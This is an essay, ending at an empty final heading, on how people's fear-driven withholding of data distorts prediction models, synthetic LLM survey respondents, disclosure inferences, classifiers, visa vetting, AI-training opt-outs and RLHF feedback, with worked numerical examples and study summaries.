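Many prediction models use gaps in the data as information. The developer adds a variable that equals 1 if a value is missing and 0 if it is present, and the model learns what usually goes with a gap. This often works well. In a 2018 study of two Boston hospitals, Denis Agniel and colleagues found that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted a patient's survival better than the result did. Timing is informative because doctors order tests at three in the morning when they are worried about a patient.

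A model can use blanks this way even when the data are missing not at random, because it doesn't have to recover the missing values. The method only requires that blanks keep the same meaning, which can change very quickly when people fear being recorded.

Suppose that 100 patients a month arrive at a hospital too ill to give an address, and 60 of them need intensive care. A model learns that a blank address means a 60% chance of intensive care. Then news breaks that immigration officers can see patients' addresses, and another 200 patients a month leave the line blank, of whom 10 need intensive care. The true rate among patients with blank addresses is now 70 in 300, or 23%, but the model still predicts 60%.

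Retraining would lower the prediction to 23%, but that figure would be wrong for almost everyone, since the rate is 60% among the patients who couldn't answer and 5% among those who chose not to. To tell the two groups apart, the hospital would have to record why each address is missing, which frightened patients may not want to explain. Judging one person by a blank is also a problem because people can learn how others will interpret their silence and respond to it.

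### When a model drives people out of its own data

In the address example, an outside event changed what people disclosed. Deploying a model can also change what they disclose. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies models whose predictions change the population they describe. The paper focuses on a loop in which an organization deploys a model, people respond, and the organization retrains the model on the new data and redeploys it. A model is stable if retraining on the data collected after its deployment produces the same model.

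The paper proves that repeated retraining settles at a stable point when people's reactions are weak enough, specifically when ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error rises away from its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. A stable model can still be inaccurate about the population when people hide from the data.

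In a hypothetical district of 10,000 people, 1,000 are at risk of deportation. An agency estimates their share of the population from clinic records and conducts raids in proportion to its estimate. Each percentage point in the estimate drives 5% of the at-risk people out of the records. If the agency starts with the correct figure of 10%, half of them disappear from the records, which now contain 500 at-risk people among 9,500, or 5.3%. The agency retrains and scales back the raids, some people return, and the estimate rises to 7.6%. After a few more rounds it settles near 6.8%.

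The model's estimate then matches every new batch of records, so a routine check would find nothing wrong, even though a third of the at-risk people are missing and the estimate is a third too low. If each percentage point of the estimate drove away 10% of at-risk people instead, the estimate would never settle. It would alternate between 10% and zero as they all left and came back.

There is decent evidence for part of this loop. Uninsured emergency visits in Los Angeles rose after the government announced that it might count more benefits against immigrants, so people do respond to how officials use a record. In Dallas, patients asked clinic workers whether their information was helping ICE locate them. Drishti Pillai of KFF told The Texas Tribune that policies such as the Texas hospital question had made immigrants less likely to seek care. If so, asking the question reduced the number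 of visits the state counted. The rest of the loop, in which an agency retrains a model on the less complete records and acts on the result, is an inference.

Predictive policing has a better-known loop that works in the opposite direction. A model sends officers to a neighborhood, they record more crime because they are there, and the model uses the new records to send them back. Where residents fear the police, both loops can operate at once, with officers recording more offenses on the street while residents report fewer offenses in their homes.

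### Language models as substitutes for respondents

Companies now sell surveys in which language models answer in place of people. Some prompts describe an invented person, while others create a "digital twin" by giving the model detailed information about a real person to imitate. If this worked for people who avoid surveys, an analyst could fill in their missing answers without contacting anyone.

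*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an encouraging early study that used interviews to build digital twins of more than 1,000 people. On a major American social survey, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers when asked again. People who agree to a long interview are a poor sample for learning about people who hide.

Later results are worse. In September 2026, Pew Research Center tested AI twins of its own survey panelists. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

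In *Necessary for What?* (November 2026), Wang, Shan and Ku looked more closely at what a model does with a person's demographic details. They used two American surveys, one about economic inequality and one about national identity, and asked models to predict answers that respondents had already given. Each prompt contained eight of a respondent's other answers. Some prompts added the respondent's own record of 15 demographic facts, some added a random person's record, and some added nothing. The main results come from eleven downloadable models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers gave the same information to an ordinary statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers to each question.

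They then checked 2,549 differences between groups that the human answers clearly supported. Even with the right record in the prompt, the median model's differences were about a fifth as large as the real ones. It did much better on people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, than on their attitudes:

| Group differences reproduced in the inequality survey | Median language model | Statistical model |
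|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes | 22% | 77% |

The eleven models made their worst errors on attitudes by religion and ethnic origin, where the typical difference they estimated between groups was almost zero. Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than white respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven models put the two groups within five points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven models estimated that atheists were more likely to say so.

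With the random records, the models responded mostly to the label and took little from the person's eight answers. When Wang and colleagues sorted the models' responses by the record in the prompt, the median model reproduced 36% of the real group differences in the inequality survey, but it reproduced 12% when they sorted the same responses by who the respondents really were. Larger models did better, but even the best, including three commercial ones, reproduced about 60% of the differences in that survey, compared with 82% for the statistical model.

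Pew's findings seem to contradict this. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Different scoring methods may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to each possible answer, while Pew collected one answer per twin. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 55% probability for one group and 45% for another, a difference of ten points. If the program always takes the most likely answer, everyone in the first group answers "yes" and everyone in the second answers "no". Wang and colleagues suggest that drawing single answers has a similar effect, but they didn't test it. A synthetic survey may therefore understate or overstate a group difference depending on how the researcher extracts the answers.

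### Simulated secrets

Unlike the previous two tests, *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026) asked models about concealment. The researchers created 627 fictional women who had had abortions, matching the overall demographics of 627 real American clinic patients. They then had five language models fill in the questionnaire the patients had answered, once for each fictional woman. One item asked how often the woman had withheld information about the abortion from someone close to her. Among the real patients, 36% answered "Never", but no model chose that answer in more than 9,000 simulated responses.

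Most answers fell into a single category. One model answered "Once" 98% of the time, and another answered "More than once" 97% of the time. The answers varied so little that the researchers had to drop a planned test of whether women who felt more stigma hid more.

The settings exaggerate the zero. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes output more predictable by raising each answer's probability to roughly the tenth power and rescaling. An answer with a 20% chance against a rival's 50% would then come up about once in 10,000 tries. So the result shows that "Never" was not a leading answer for any of these women, though it may still have had some probability before the rescaling.

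The true share answering "Never" may be below 36%, because women who had told nobody about their abortion were probably less willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. The sample also predates the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, and women may have become more secretive since, but neither effect makes a share of zero plausible.

The models also made mistakes about which women worry more about being judged. Black women in the real sample worried less than white women did, but four of the five models gave Black women higher worry scores. One model sometimes refused to answer, more often for teenagers, very religious women and women who hadn't finished high school. The simulated sample therefore also had nonresponse, concentrated among women who may have particular reason to keep an abortion secret.

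### Whether missing text is to blame

Strategic absence is a possible but unproven explanation for these failures. If people who fear exposure write less about themselves in public, a model trained on public text would learn about them from journalists, officials and strangers. Wang and colleagues found some support for part of this. Six of their eleven models predicted that respondents of Mexican origin would be less likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. The respondents reported the opposite, and the statistical model, which learned only from survey answers, reversed none of these differences. The researchers consider the error consistent with associations that the models learned from text, but they did not examine the training text. A false association could come from what people wrote as easily as from what they left out.

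Other results fit the argument badly. Catholics, atheists and Republicans are hardly absent from public writing, yet models misrepresented them too. A woman who writes publicly about her abortion has disclosed it, and one who tells nobody leaves no text, so if the simplest version of the argument were right, models would underestimate secrecy. In the abortion study, they overestimated it. Perhaps they learned from anonymous posts by women who couldn't tell their families, or perhaps later training made them cautious about sensitive subjects. Sharma and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

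Both studies also had to compare the models with people who had answered a survey. Wang and colleagues left out many comparisons involving small groups, for which they think the models' associations may be weakest. Nobody therefore knows how well a model represents people who would refuse the survey, and an analyst who uses one to fill in for them is relying on untested answers.

Researchers could test the cause directly by removing what members of one group wrote about a risky subject from a body of text, then training one model on the full text and another on the rest. They could compare both models' answers with the group's real answers. A third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random, would help show whether the errors come from having less text or from losing what people had reason to hide.

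## What observers and classifiers conclude about a person who withholds

A caseworker with a half-empty claim form, or a program that scores loan applications, has to assess one person without information about why the answers are missing. The obvious guess is that the applicant has something to hide.

Economists have an argument for assuming that a person who withholds information is hiding something bad. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed people who can prove what they know but can't fake the proof. If proof costs nothing, observers come to treat silence as the worst possible news, and nearly everyone with something better to show discloses it. Economists call this process unraveling.

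Suppose ten job applicants each hold a certificate with a test score, and the scores are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Applicants can withhold their certificates but cannot forge them. The employer pays each applicant a daily wage, in dollars, equal to the score it expects that person to have. If all ten stay silent, the employer expects the average score, 55, from each. The five applicants with 60 or more can earn more by showing their certificates, so they do. The silent applicants now average 30, so those with 40 and 50 show theirs too. The average among those still silent falls to 20, and the applicant with 30 shows the certificate. It then falls to 15, and the applicant with 20 does the same. Only the applicant with 10 is still silent, and the employer can infer that score from the silence.

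### Why silence usually stays ambiguous

Unraveling can stop early if disclosure costs money. Suppose the testing company charges $22 for a copy of the certificate. Applicants who scored 60 or more still buy one, but the other five don't. Those five average 30, so the applicant with 50 would spend $22 to gain $20. The employer therefore pays each of the five $30, which underpays the applicants with 40 and 50.

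Doubt about whether a person has anything to disclose has a similar effect. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers whose investors can't tell whether the managers have news. Suppose disclosure is free again, but ten more applicants never took the test and can't prove their ability, which is the same on average as the others'. The employer expects about 46 from anyone without a certificate, so applicants with 50 or more show theirs and the remaining four stay silent. Those four gain by blending in with the untested applicants, who each lose about nine dollars a day although they have hidden nothing.

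Fear is another reason to withhold. It varies from person to person and may have little to do with whether the answer would help or hurt the person in the decision at hand. A pregnant woman may easily qualify for a health program and still be afraid to give her address. How much an observer can infer from her silence then depends on how many other people are afraid.

### When honest people hide too

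Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 claimants, of whom 100 commit fraud. It asks to see everyone's bank statements, and all 100 fraudsters refuse. If h is the share of honest claimants who also refuse, Bayes' rule gives

P(fraud | refuses) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × h)

| Honest claimants who refuse | Honest people among the refusers | Fraudsters among the refusers | Probability that a refuser is a fraudster |
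|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 30% | 270 | 100 | 27% |
| 60% | 540 | 100 | 16% |
| 100% | 900 | 100 | 10% |

If nobody refuses out of fear, a refusal proves guilt, as in complete unraveling. If everybody refuses, a refusal provides no information, and the probability of guilt is 10%, the same as for any claimant.

A model trained when 30% of honest claimants refuse assigns every refuser a 27% probability of fraud. A scandal about false accusations then raises the share of honest claimants who refuse to 60%. The model still assigns each refuser a 27% probability, so it predicts 173 fraudsters among the 640 refusers, although there are still only 100. In the agency's files, fraud appears to have risen by 73%.

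Fear can also differ between groups at the same time. Suppose half of the claimants have a relative without legal status, and fraud is equally common in both halves. Half of the honest claimants with such a relative refuse, compared with a tenth of the other honest claimants. The probability of fraud is then 18% for a refuser with such a relative and 53% for any other refuser. A model without data on relatives assigns 27% to both, so it overstates the probability of fraud for the people who have the most to fear from the record. Retraining on newer cases wouldn't correct this.

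Refusing to provide statements is evidence of fraud only if fraudsters refuse more often than honest claimants do. A careful fraudster may prefer to submit forged statements, because a complete file attracts less attention. If 100 of 1,000 claimants are fraudsters, and half of them submit forgeries while the other half refuse, there are 50 fraudsters among the refusers. If 60% of the honest claimants also refuse, those 50 are only 8.5% of the 590 refusers. Fraudsters make up 10% of all claimants, so refusing would be slight evidence of honesty. An agency can't tell from blank forms alone which group refuses more often.

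### How people judge those who won't answer

*Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments in which observers consistently judged people harshly for refusing to answer. In one, 126 participants chose between two possible dates. One had answered "frequently" to questions such as whether they had ever neglected to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. The other had ticked "Choose not to answer". According to the Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016), 64% preferred the person who had admitted such behaviour, even though the other could at worst have been equally bad.

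Participants objected more to the choice to hide than to the missing answer. When the researchers added a third person who was missing some answers, supposedly because of a computer glitch, participants were still least interested in the person who had declined to answer. They also penalized people for withholding flattering information about donating blood.

In a hiring experiment, two candidates were asked for their lowest grade on a final exam. One admitted to an F and the other declined to answer, and 89% of participants hired the one with the F. Yet when asked, participants guessed that the hidden grade was better than an F. Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), an interview with Leslie John, describes a test with real money. One player received $5 and could pass any part of it to a partner. The researchers tripled this amount, and the partner decided how much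 to return. Players sent less to partners who had declined to answer questions, which suggests that they trusted those partners less.

People who withhold information don't seem to expect observers to think less of them for it. When participants imagined that they occasionally smoked marijuana, 70% chose not to answer a job application's question about drug use, although participants acting as employers preferred applicants who admitted it. John suggests that people learn from the shock on others' faces when they confess something, but rarely find out that someone trusts them less because they refused to answer. She also limits the finding to direct questions, since an interviewer who never asks about drugs won't notice that an applicant didn't mention them.

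These observers saw a refusal without a reason, so the results don't show how they would treat a patient who explained that she was afraid of deportation. People may hold silence against someone even when they understand the motive. *Unequal treatment toward copartisans versus non-copartisans* examines a money game in which some partners learned a participant's political party and withheld their own. One Democrat felt "slighted" and sent little money. Another, a strong Democrat, would have sent half to a partner from either party, but took the silence to mean that the partner was a Republican who expected to be punished, and held it against them. Two comments can't show how common either reaction is.

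#### Trusting too little and guessing too high

Other observers have trusted silence too much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested unraveling in a laboratory game. One player knew a secret number and could show it or stay silent, but could not lie about it. That player earned more if the other guessed high. As the theory predicts, players disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones. But many guessers, at least without repeated feedback, guessed too high when the other player stayed silent. The players who knew the numbers predicted these reactions fairly accurately, so they could tell when staying silent would earn them more.

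The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different judgments. Participants in the hiring experiment distrusted the candidate who hid a grade, but they still guessed that the grade was better than an F. Under complete unraveling they should have guessed an F, since anyone with a better grade would have disclosed it. They were therefore as lenient about the hidden fact as Jin and colleagues' participants. They judged the candidate's character harshly, but character has little relevance in a game where chance assigns the numbers.

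For someone who hides out of fear, the harsh judgment probably matters more. The participants guessed generously about the candidate's exam grade, but the candidate still didn't get the job. Leniency is also a mistake only if people hide mainly because they have bad news, as they do in the laboratory game. If 60% of honest benefit claimants refuse to show their bank statements, an observer who assumes the worst will be wrong far more often than one who reads little into the refusal.

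Language models that screen applications may have picked up both habits from human writing. Researchers could test this, as the experiments suggest, by giving a model four versions of the same application and comparing its ratings. The versions would contain an admission, a refusal, a refusal the applicant attributes to fear, and an answer lost to a technical fault.

### Classifiers that make hiding useless

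A designer can also try to remove the incentive to hide. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of American colleges that accept either SAT or ACT scores. Some applicants take both tests and report only the better result, and the college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one.

If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject any application with a missing score, and everyone would report both. The difficulty Dye described is that some applicants took only one test, so the college can't fairly reject every incomplete application.

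In the paper's example, each score is either high or low. Ideally, the college would accept everyone with a high SAT score and everyone who took only the ACT and did well, but reject applicants with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. If it announced that policy, those applicants would withhold their SAT scores and get in with the ACT-only group. The college therefore has to accept both groups or reject both, and in the example rejecting both produces fewer errors.

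A college that lets applicants hide test scores may reject qualified people who hid nothing. Suppose 100 applicants took only the ACT and scored high, and 80 of them deserve a place. Another 200 have a high ACT score and a low SAT score, and 50 of them deserve a place. If the college could see every score, it could accept the first group and reject the second, making 70 mistakes. If the second group hides its SAT scores, the college can't tell the two groups apart. Accepting both would then mean 170 mistakes and rejecting both would mean 130, so the college makes fewer mistakes by rejecting everyone, including the 80 qualified applicants who took only the ACT.

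#### The condition and three ways to meet it

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if withholding never helps. Let f be 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and let x′ be the record x with some answers removed. The condition is

f(x) ≥ f(x′) for every such pair.

A truthful classifier can accept an incomplete record only if it would also accept every fuller record consistent with it. It therefore treats a missing answer as the worst one a person could have withheld, which applies the logic of unraveling. Requiring truthfulness doesn't reduce the accuracy a designer can achieve against people who hide information whenever doing so helps them, because for any classifier those people face, some truthful one makes the same decisions about everybody.

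The minimum-cut method finds the most accurate truthful classifier when the designer knows how common each kind of record is and how often it deserves acceptance. It treats each kind of record as a point in a network and puts it on either the "accept" or the "reject" side. Accepting a kind of record adds one mistake for each unqualified person who has it, and rejecting it adds one for each qualified person. Links of infinite weight prevent the method from rejecting a full record while accepting a shortened version of it. A standard algorithm then finds the permitted division with the fewest mistakes. In the college example, it would rule out the division with 70 mistakes and choose the one with 130. However, the method needs examples of each combination of answers, and with many questions most combinations hardly ever occur.

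Two simpler methods generalize better. Hill-climbing trains several ordinary classifiers, each using a fixed set of answers and rejecting anyone who lacks one of them. An applicant succeeds if any classifier accepts them, so leaving out an answer can't improve their chances. Hill-climbing repeatedly retrains each classifier on the people all the others reject, until the total error stops falling. The other method restricts logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers to produce a score. It codes every answer as zero or more, allows no negative weights and counts a blank as zero, so a blank can't raise the score.

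The researchers tested the methods on credit data from four countries, using four facts about each applicant. They removed 20% of the values at random to represent information missing for innocent reasons, and balanced the data so that a coin toss would be right half the time. In the table, the figure before each arrow is a method's accuracy when applicants report everything they have, and the figure after it is the accuracy when they withhold information whenever doing so helps them. The truthful methods have only one figure because withholding doesn't help applicants.

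| Method (% of decisions correct) | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| Minimum cut | 77.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 65.2 |
| Restricted logistic regression | 78.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Ordinary regression, gaps filled with averages | 79.6 → 79.1 | 66.3 → 58.0 | 71.4 → 66.0 | 67.0 → 61.8 |
| Ordinary regression, separate model for each set of answers | 80.8 → 54.5 | 63.1 → 50.8 | 67.0 → 51.1 | 66.5 → 59.0 |

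Hill-climbing was the most consistent method, but the restricted regression did best in all four countries when the researchers used all the available facts and sorted numerical values into ranges. With that setup, minimum cut did little better than chance. Filling gaps with averages worked as well as hill-climbing on the Australian and Polish data, because the average value there counted against an applicant, so nobody had a reason to hide.

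The applicants who withheld data were simulated and knew exactly how the classifier worked. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, point out that companies such as the credit scorer FICO keep their formulas secret. In their model, people have only beliefs about which classifier they face. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary methods might do better or worse against people who don't hide optimally, so the losses in the table are not a forecast.

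#### People for whom honesty is expensive

The larger problem is that the model assumes everyone wants to be accepted and can reveal an answer without penalty. Cohen and colleagues do include a penalty, but only for people who change their features. A woman who fears that her address will reach immigration officers could be harmed by answering honestly. A truthful classifier removes any advantage she might get from leaving the address blank, but she still has her reason to withhold it. When she does, the classifier treats her as harshly as it would treat anyone who could have left that blank.

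Krishnaswamy and colleagues concede that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, whom they compare to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider this "to some extent inevitable", because if applicants could succeed with an empty form, everyone could submit one. This argument is good for a competitive college but weaker for a program where few people would gain by leaving the form empty.

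The harm also depends on how many people have gaps in their data for innocent reasons. If 400 applicants in the college example had taken only the ACT and 320 of them were qualified, accepting both groups would cause 230 mistakes and rejecting both would cause 370, so the minimum-cut method would accept both. It could make the same allowance for frightened people if its training data showed how many there were and how many deserved acceptance. But the paper assumes that nobody strategically withheld anything from the training data, and leaves the other case to future work.

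### Filling the gap from other people's data

When a person refuses to share information, an organization can sometimes infer it from what other people disclose. A shadow profile is a set of inferences about someone drawn from their contacts' data. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) studied whether a social network could build such profiles even for people who had never opened an account.

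One study used data from Friendster, an early social network, to test whether the sexual orientation of people outside a network could be predicted from its members' data. It treated some users as if they had never joined and assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of the remaining users had shared their contact lists. The predictions covered the outsiders who appeared in those lists and used nothing they had disclosed about themselves. Accuracy improved as the network grew and more of its members shared information, so a person's privacy depended partly on other people's decisions.

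The inference works because people tend to know others like themselves. Suppose 5% of a city's residents lack legal status, and they make up 30% of one another's contacts and 5% of everyone else's. A woman who has never used the network appears in five users' contact lists, and the company knows that three of those users lack legal status and two have it. If each contact counts as independent evidence, the probability that she lacks legal status rises from 5% to 86%. She could still be a citizen, since someone who works at a legal aid office might have the same five contacts.

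The Friendster researchers made the task easier by choosing at random which users had shared their contact lists. In a city where people fear deportation, those without legal status and their relatives would probably share less. The lists the company received would show her safer contacts and leave out many of the others. A model that treated those lists as a fair sample would underestimate her risk, so she gets some protection when her friends also hide.

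### Private accounts and visa applications

Since 2025, American visa policy has treated online privacy as possible evidence of deception. In a cable to embassies that May, *Enhanced vetting for All Nonimmigrant Visa Applicants Traveling to Harvard University* (2025), the State Department told officers to consider whether private social media accounts, or no online presence at all, "may be reflective of evasiveness" and call an applicant's credibility into question. Officers had to put otherwise eligible applicants on hold, ask them to make all their accounts public, and send the cases to a fraud prevention unit.

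In June the department extended the vetting to all student and exchange visitors. The new cable warned that limited visibility "could be construed as an effort to evade or hide certain activity," according to *US embassies must vet students for ‘hostile attitudes’* (2025), a CNN report carried by Saudi Gazette. *State Dep’t Reopens Student and Exchange Visitor Visa Appointments*, a post by the immigration law firm Law and Border, points out that the department had previously said it would view only what applicants chose to share publicly.

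Both cables let officers use their judgment, since "may" and "could" don't require them to assume the worst. Even so, a private account is weak evidence of danger. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is dangerous, every dangerous applicant keeps their accounts private, and 40% of the others do too. Finding that an applicant's accounts are private then raises the probability that they are dangerous from 0.1% to 0.25%. Someone with no accounts is like the untested job applicant, because they have nothing to make public.

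According to the State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026), the online review also covered temporary workers, fiancés, religious workers, and people applying as witnesses, informants or victims by September 2026. It expanded to foreign journalists on October 1. A crime victim may keep an account private because of an abuser, and a journalist may do so to protect sources. The announcement includes an instruction for journalists to make their profiles public, but no guidance for officers on how to interpret a refusal.

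An officer's request also changes what a private account means. Some people never touch their privacy settings, so before the request, a private account may not reflect any decision. After it, keeping the account private means refusing a direct request, and John and colleagues found that observers penalize silence in that situation.

### Refusals that somebody else chose

Website owners can refuse to let AI companies train on their pages, usually by adding a line to robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may collect. *Who sets the consent signal* (Lawenda, 2026) found that these opt-outs often come from the default settings of platforms and hosting companies rather than from a decision by the owner. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and found opt-outs on 0.7% to 3.8% of each country's sites. Default settings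 accounted for 15% to 78% of those opt-outs.

Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, a company that runs online shops for merchants. Its default setting allows search engines but disallows AI training. The opt-out appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, which suggests that a single software update added it. Without Shoptet's template, the share of Czech sites with an opt-out would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

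On platforms that refuse by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners have to switch it on. A merchant who keeps the default may agree with it or may never have seen the setting. The refusal therefore mostly reflects which platform hosts the shop, rather than whether the merchant distrusts AI or has something to hide.

Lawenda also compared Slovak sites on a list from Common Crawl, an archive that supplies much of the text for training AI models, with sites from a random sample of registered domains. Defaults accounted for 71% of the opt-outs on the Common Crawl list but 30% in the random sample. Common Crawl skips sites that block its crawler, so they rarely appear on the list, and many of those blocks are in files written for a single site or come from a setting that the owner switched on. A researcher who relied on the list would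 therefore underestimate how many owners refuse deliberately.

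## Learning human values when some people give no feedback

Opt-outs affect the text a language model first learns from. Developers then train the model further on people's judgments of its answers, so missing feedback can also distort what the model treats as a good answer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict those preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

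Fear can lead a program to infer the wrong reason for someone's choice, or it can keep that person out of the data. Getting more people to take part helps only with the second problem.

### Wanting to see a doctor and staying home

Suppose that a clinic visit is worth 2 points to a patient without legal status, compared with staying home, but that the risk of exposure costs her 3. In a logistic model of choice, people usually take the better option but sometimes don't, and the probability of going is

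P(go) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value − cost))

Her value minus cost is −1, so she goes 27% of the time.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards, from behavior to the values behind it. If patients like her go 27% of the time, the program computes ln(0.27 / 0.73), which is about −1. If its model of the decision includes exposure, the program can infer only that the value of the visit minus the harm of exposure is −1. If the model leaves exposure out, the program infers that the visit itself is worth −1, meaning that these patients would rather not see a doctor. Data on a thousand more patients like her would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting it.

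The mistake does harm when the program acts on it. A scheduling system designed to give patients what they want would stop offering these patients appointments. If the clinic found a way to treat people without recording their addresses, these patients would go 88% of the time, but the program would still predict 27%.

Combining data from all patients makes the problem harder to notice but doesn't solve it. If only a fifth of the patients face the risk, and a visit is worth 2 to everyone, overall attendance is 76%. A program that treats all patients alike then infers that a visit is worth about 1.1, which is too low for everyone.

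To separate how much patients value a visit from how much exposure deters them, the program needs to compare people who face the same decision with different amounts of exposure. In this example, the log odds of going are −1 for patients at risk and 2 for the others, and the difference of 3 measures how much exposure deters the patients at risk. But this works only if the visit is worth the same to both groups, which attendance data can't confirm. If patients at risk are sicker because they have put off care, a visit is worth more to them, and the method understates how much exposure deters them.

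#### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran studied a similar problem he called preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to express a preference in public that differs from their private one. In his account, people deciding what to say consider what they want, how others will treat them for saying it, and the discomfort of not speaking their minds. The harm from exposure in the clinic example corresponds to the social penalty in Kuran's account.

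Kuran used the idea to explain why hardly anyone foresaw the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. Many people who supported those governments in public opposed them in private, and joining in became safer once enough of their neighbors protested. A model trained on what East Germans told officials in 1988 might well have inferred that they were content, and its predictions would have failed within about a year.

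A falsified preference, like a false address, is a wrong value rather than a missing one. But a program that learns from choices may not distinguish between the two. For example, a patient who stays home has no entry in the clinic's files, yet a program that learns from attendance counts her as having chosen not to go.

Forced choices can also produce false answers from people who would rather not answer. An annotator whose job is to pick the better of two answers about abortion may not be free to skip the question. If she worries about who will see her ratings, she may pick the answer that seems safer, even if she thinks the other is better.

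#### Consistent answers can still be false

Other people give answers when they have no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers too readily assume that annotators have preferences and that the rating task captures them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or formed them on the spot based on how the question was worded.

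Ghafouri and colleagues propose finding such answers by checking whether a person responds consistently, for example when an item is repeated or reworded. In their analysis of two feedback datasets, dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

These checks make sense for people with no settled opinion but are poorly suited to people who are afraid to say what they think. Someone hiding her view can pass by giving the same safe answer every time. If she occasionally tells the truth, she looks inconsistent, and a filter may throw out all her answers, including the honest ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for annotators who consistently understand a word such as "helpful" differently from the researchers, since their ratings are stable too.

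### Whose preferences a reward model learns

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. Its researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and its customers supplied the prompts. Many of those customers had come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged that these people did not represent everyone whom language models affect, and described the result as alignment to a particular reference group.

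Large companies still employ full-time annotators, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). Most people's preferences are missing from such a small panel because nobody asked for them, which isn't strategic absence. The paper explores collecting comparisons from a chatbot's ordinary users instead. This includes far more people, but they can choose whether to respond and have no obligation to answer carefully.

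Researchers know of several ways in which people's choice to give feedback skews the data. *WildFeedback* (2024), a project that extracts preferences from real conversations with chatbots, found that users are more likely to give feedback when they are dissatisfied, so its data may overrepresent complaints. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare models in French. It warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers, and that a faster answer may look better than it is. Because the government runs the site, a visitor without legal status might have a further reason to withhold feedback.

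#### When the minority wins the vote

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot that can answer a question about deportation in two ways. Among the 8,000 users who are not at risk of deportation, 56% prefer answer A. Among the 2,000 who could be at risk, only 10% prefer A, and the rest prefer answer B. Overall, 46.8% of users prefer A, so B is more popular.

Half of the first group gives feedback but only 5% of the second does, so the developer receives 4,000 votes from the first group and 100 from the second. Of these 4,100 votes, 2,250 (54.9%) are for A, so A appears to have won.

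This error changes the reward model's scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard one for comparisons, the first answer's score minus the second's equals the log odds that someone prefers the first. A would score 0.13 points below B if everyone had voted, but it scores 0.20 points above B with the votes the developer received. The language model then learns to favor A, and if the training is strong enough, it may give A to nearly everyone, including the 1,800 at-risk users who wanted B.

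A developer who knows which group each voter belongs to can correct for this by counting each vote from the first group twice and each vote from the second group 20 times. The total for A is then 4,480 plus 200, which gives the true 46.8%.

That correction works only if the 100 voters in the second group are typical of it, and fear may make them atypical. Suppose B explains how to challenge a deportation order, so voting for it could suggest that the voter faces one. If 50 of the 200 people in the group who prefer A vote, and 50 of the 1,800 who prefer B do, the group's feedback rate is still 5%, but its votes now split evenly.

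| | All users | Votes, if silence is unrelated to opinion within each group | Votes, if at-risk users who prefer B are quieter |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A, users with nothing to fear | 4,480 of 8,000 | 2,240 of 4,000 | 2,240 of 4,000 |
| For A, users at risk | 200 of 2,000 | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Support for A, unweighted | 46.8% | 54.9% | 55.9% |
| Support for A, reweighted by group | 46.8% | 46.8% | 54.8% |

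In the last column, reweighting removes only one of the nine points of error, and A still wins. The votes would look the same if the at-risk users were evenly divided, so the developer can't discover the problem from the feedback. The developer may also be unable to form the groups, because a user who is afraid to vote for B is unlikely to have entered her immigration status in her profile.

#### Questions that nobody asks

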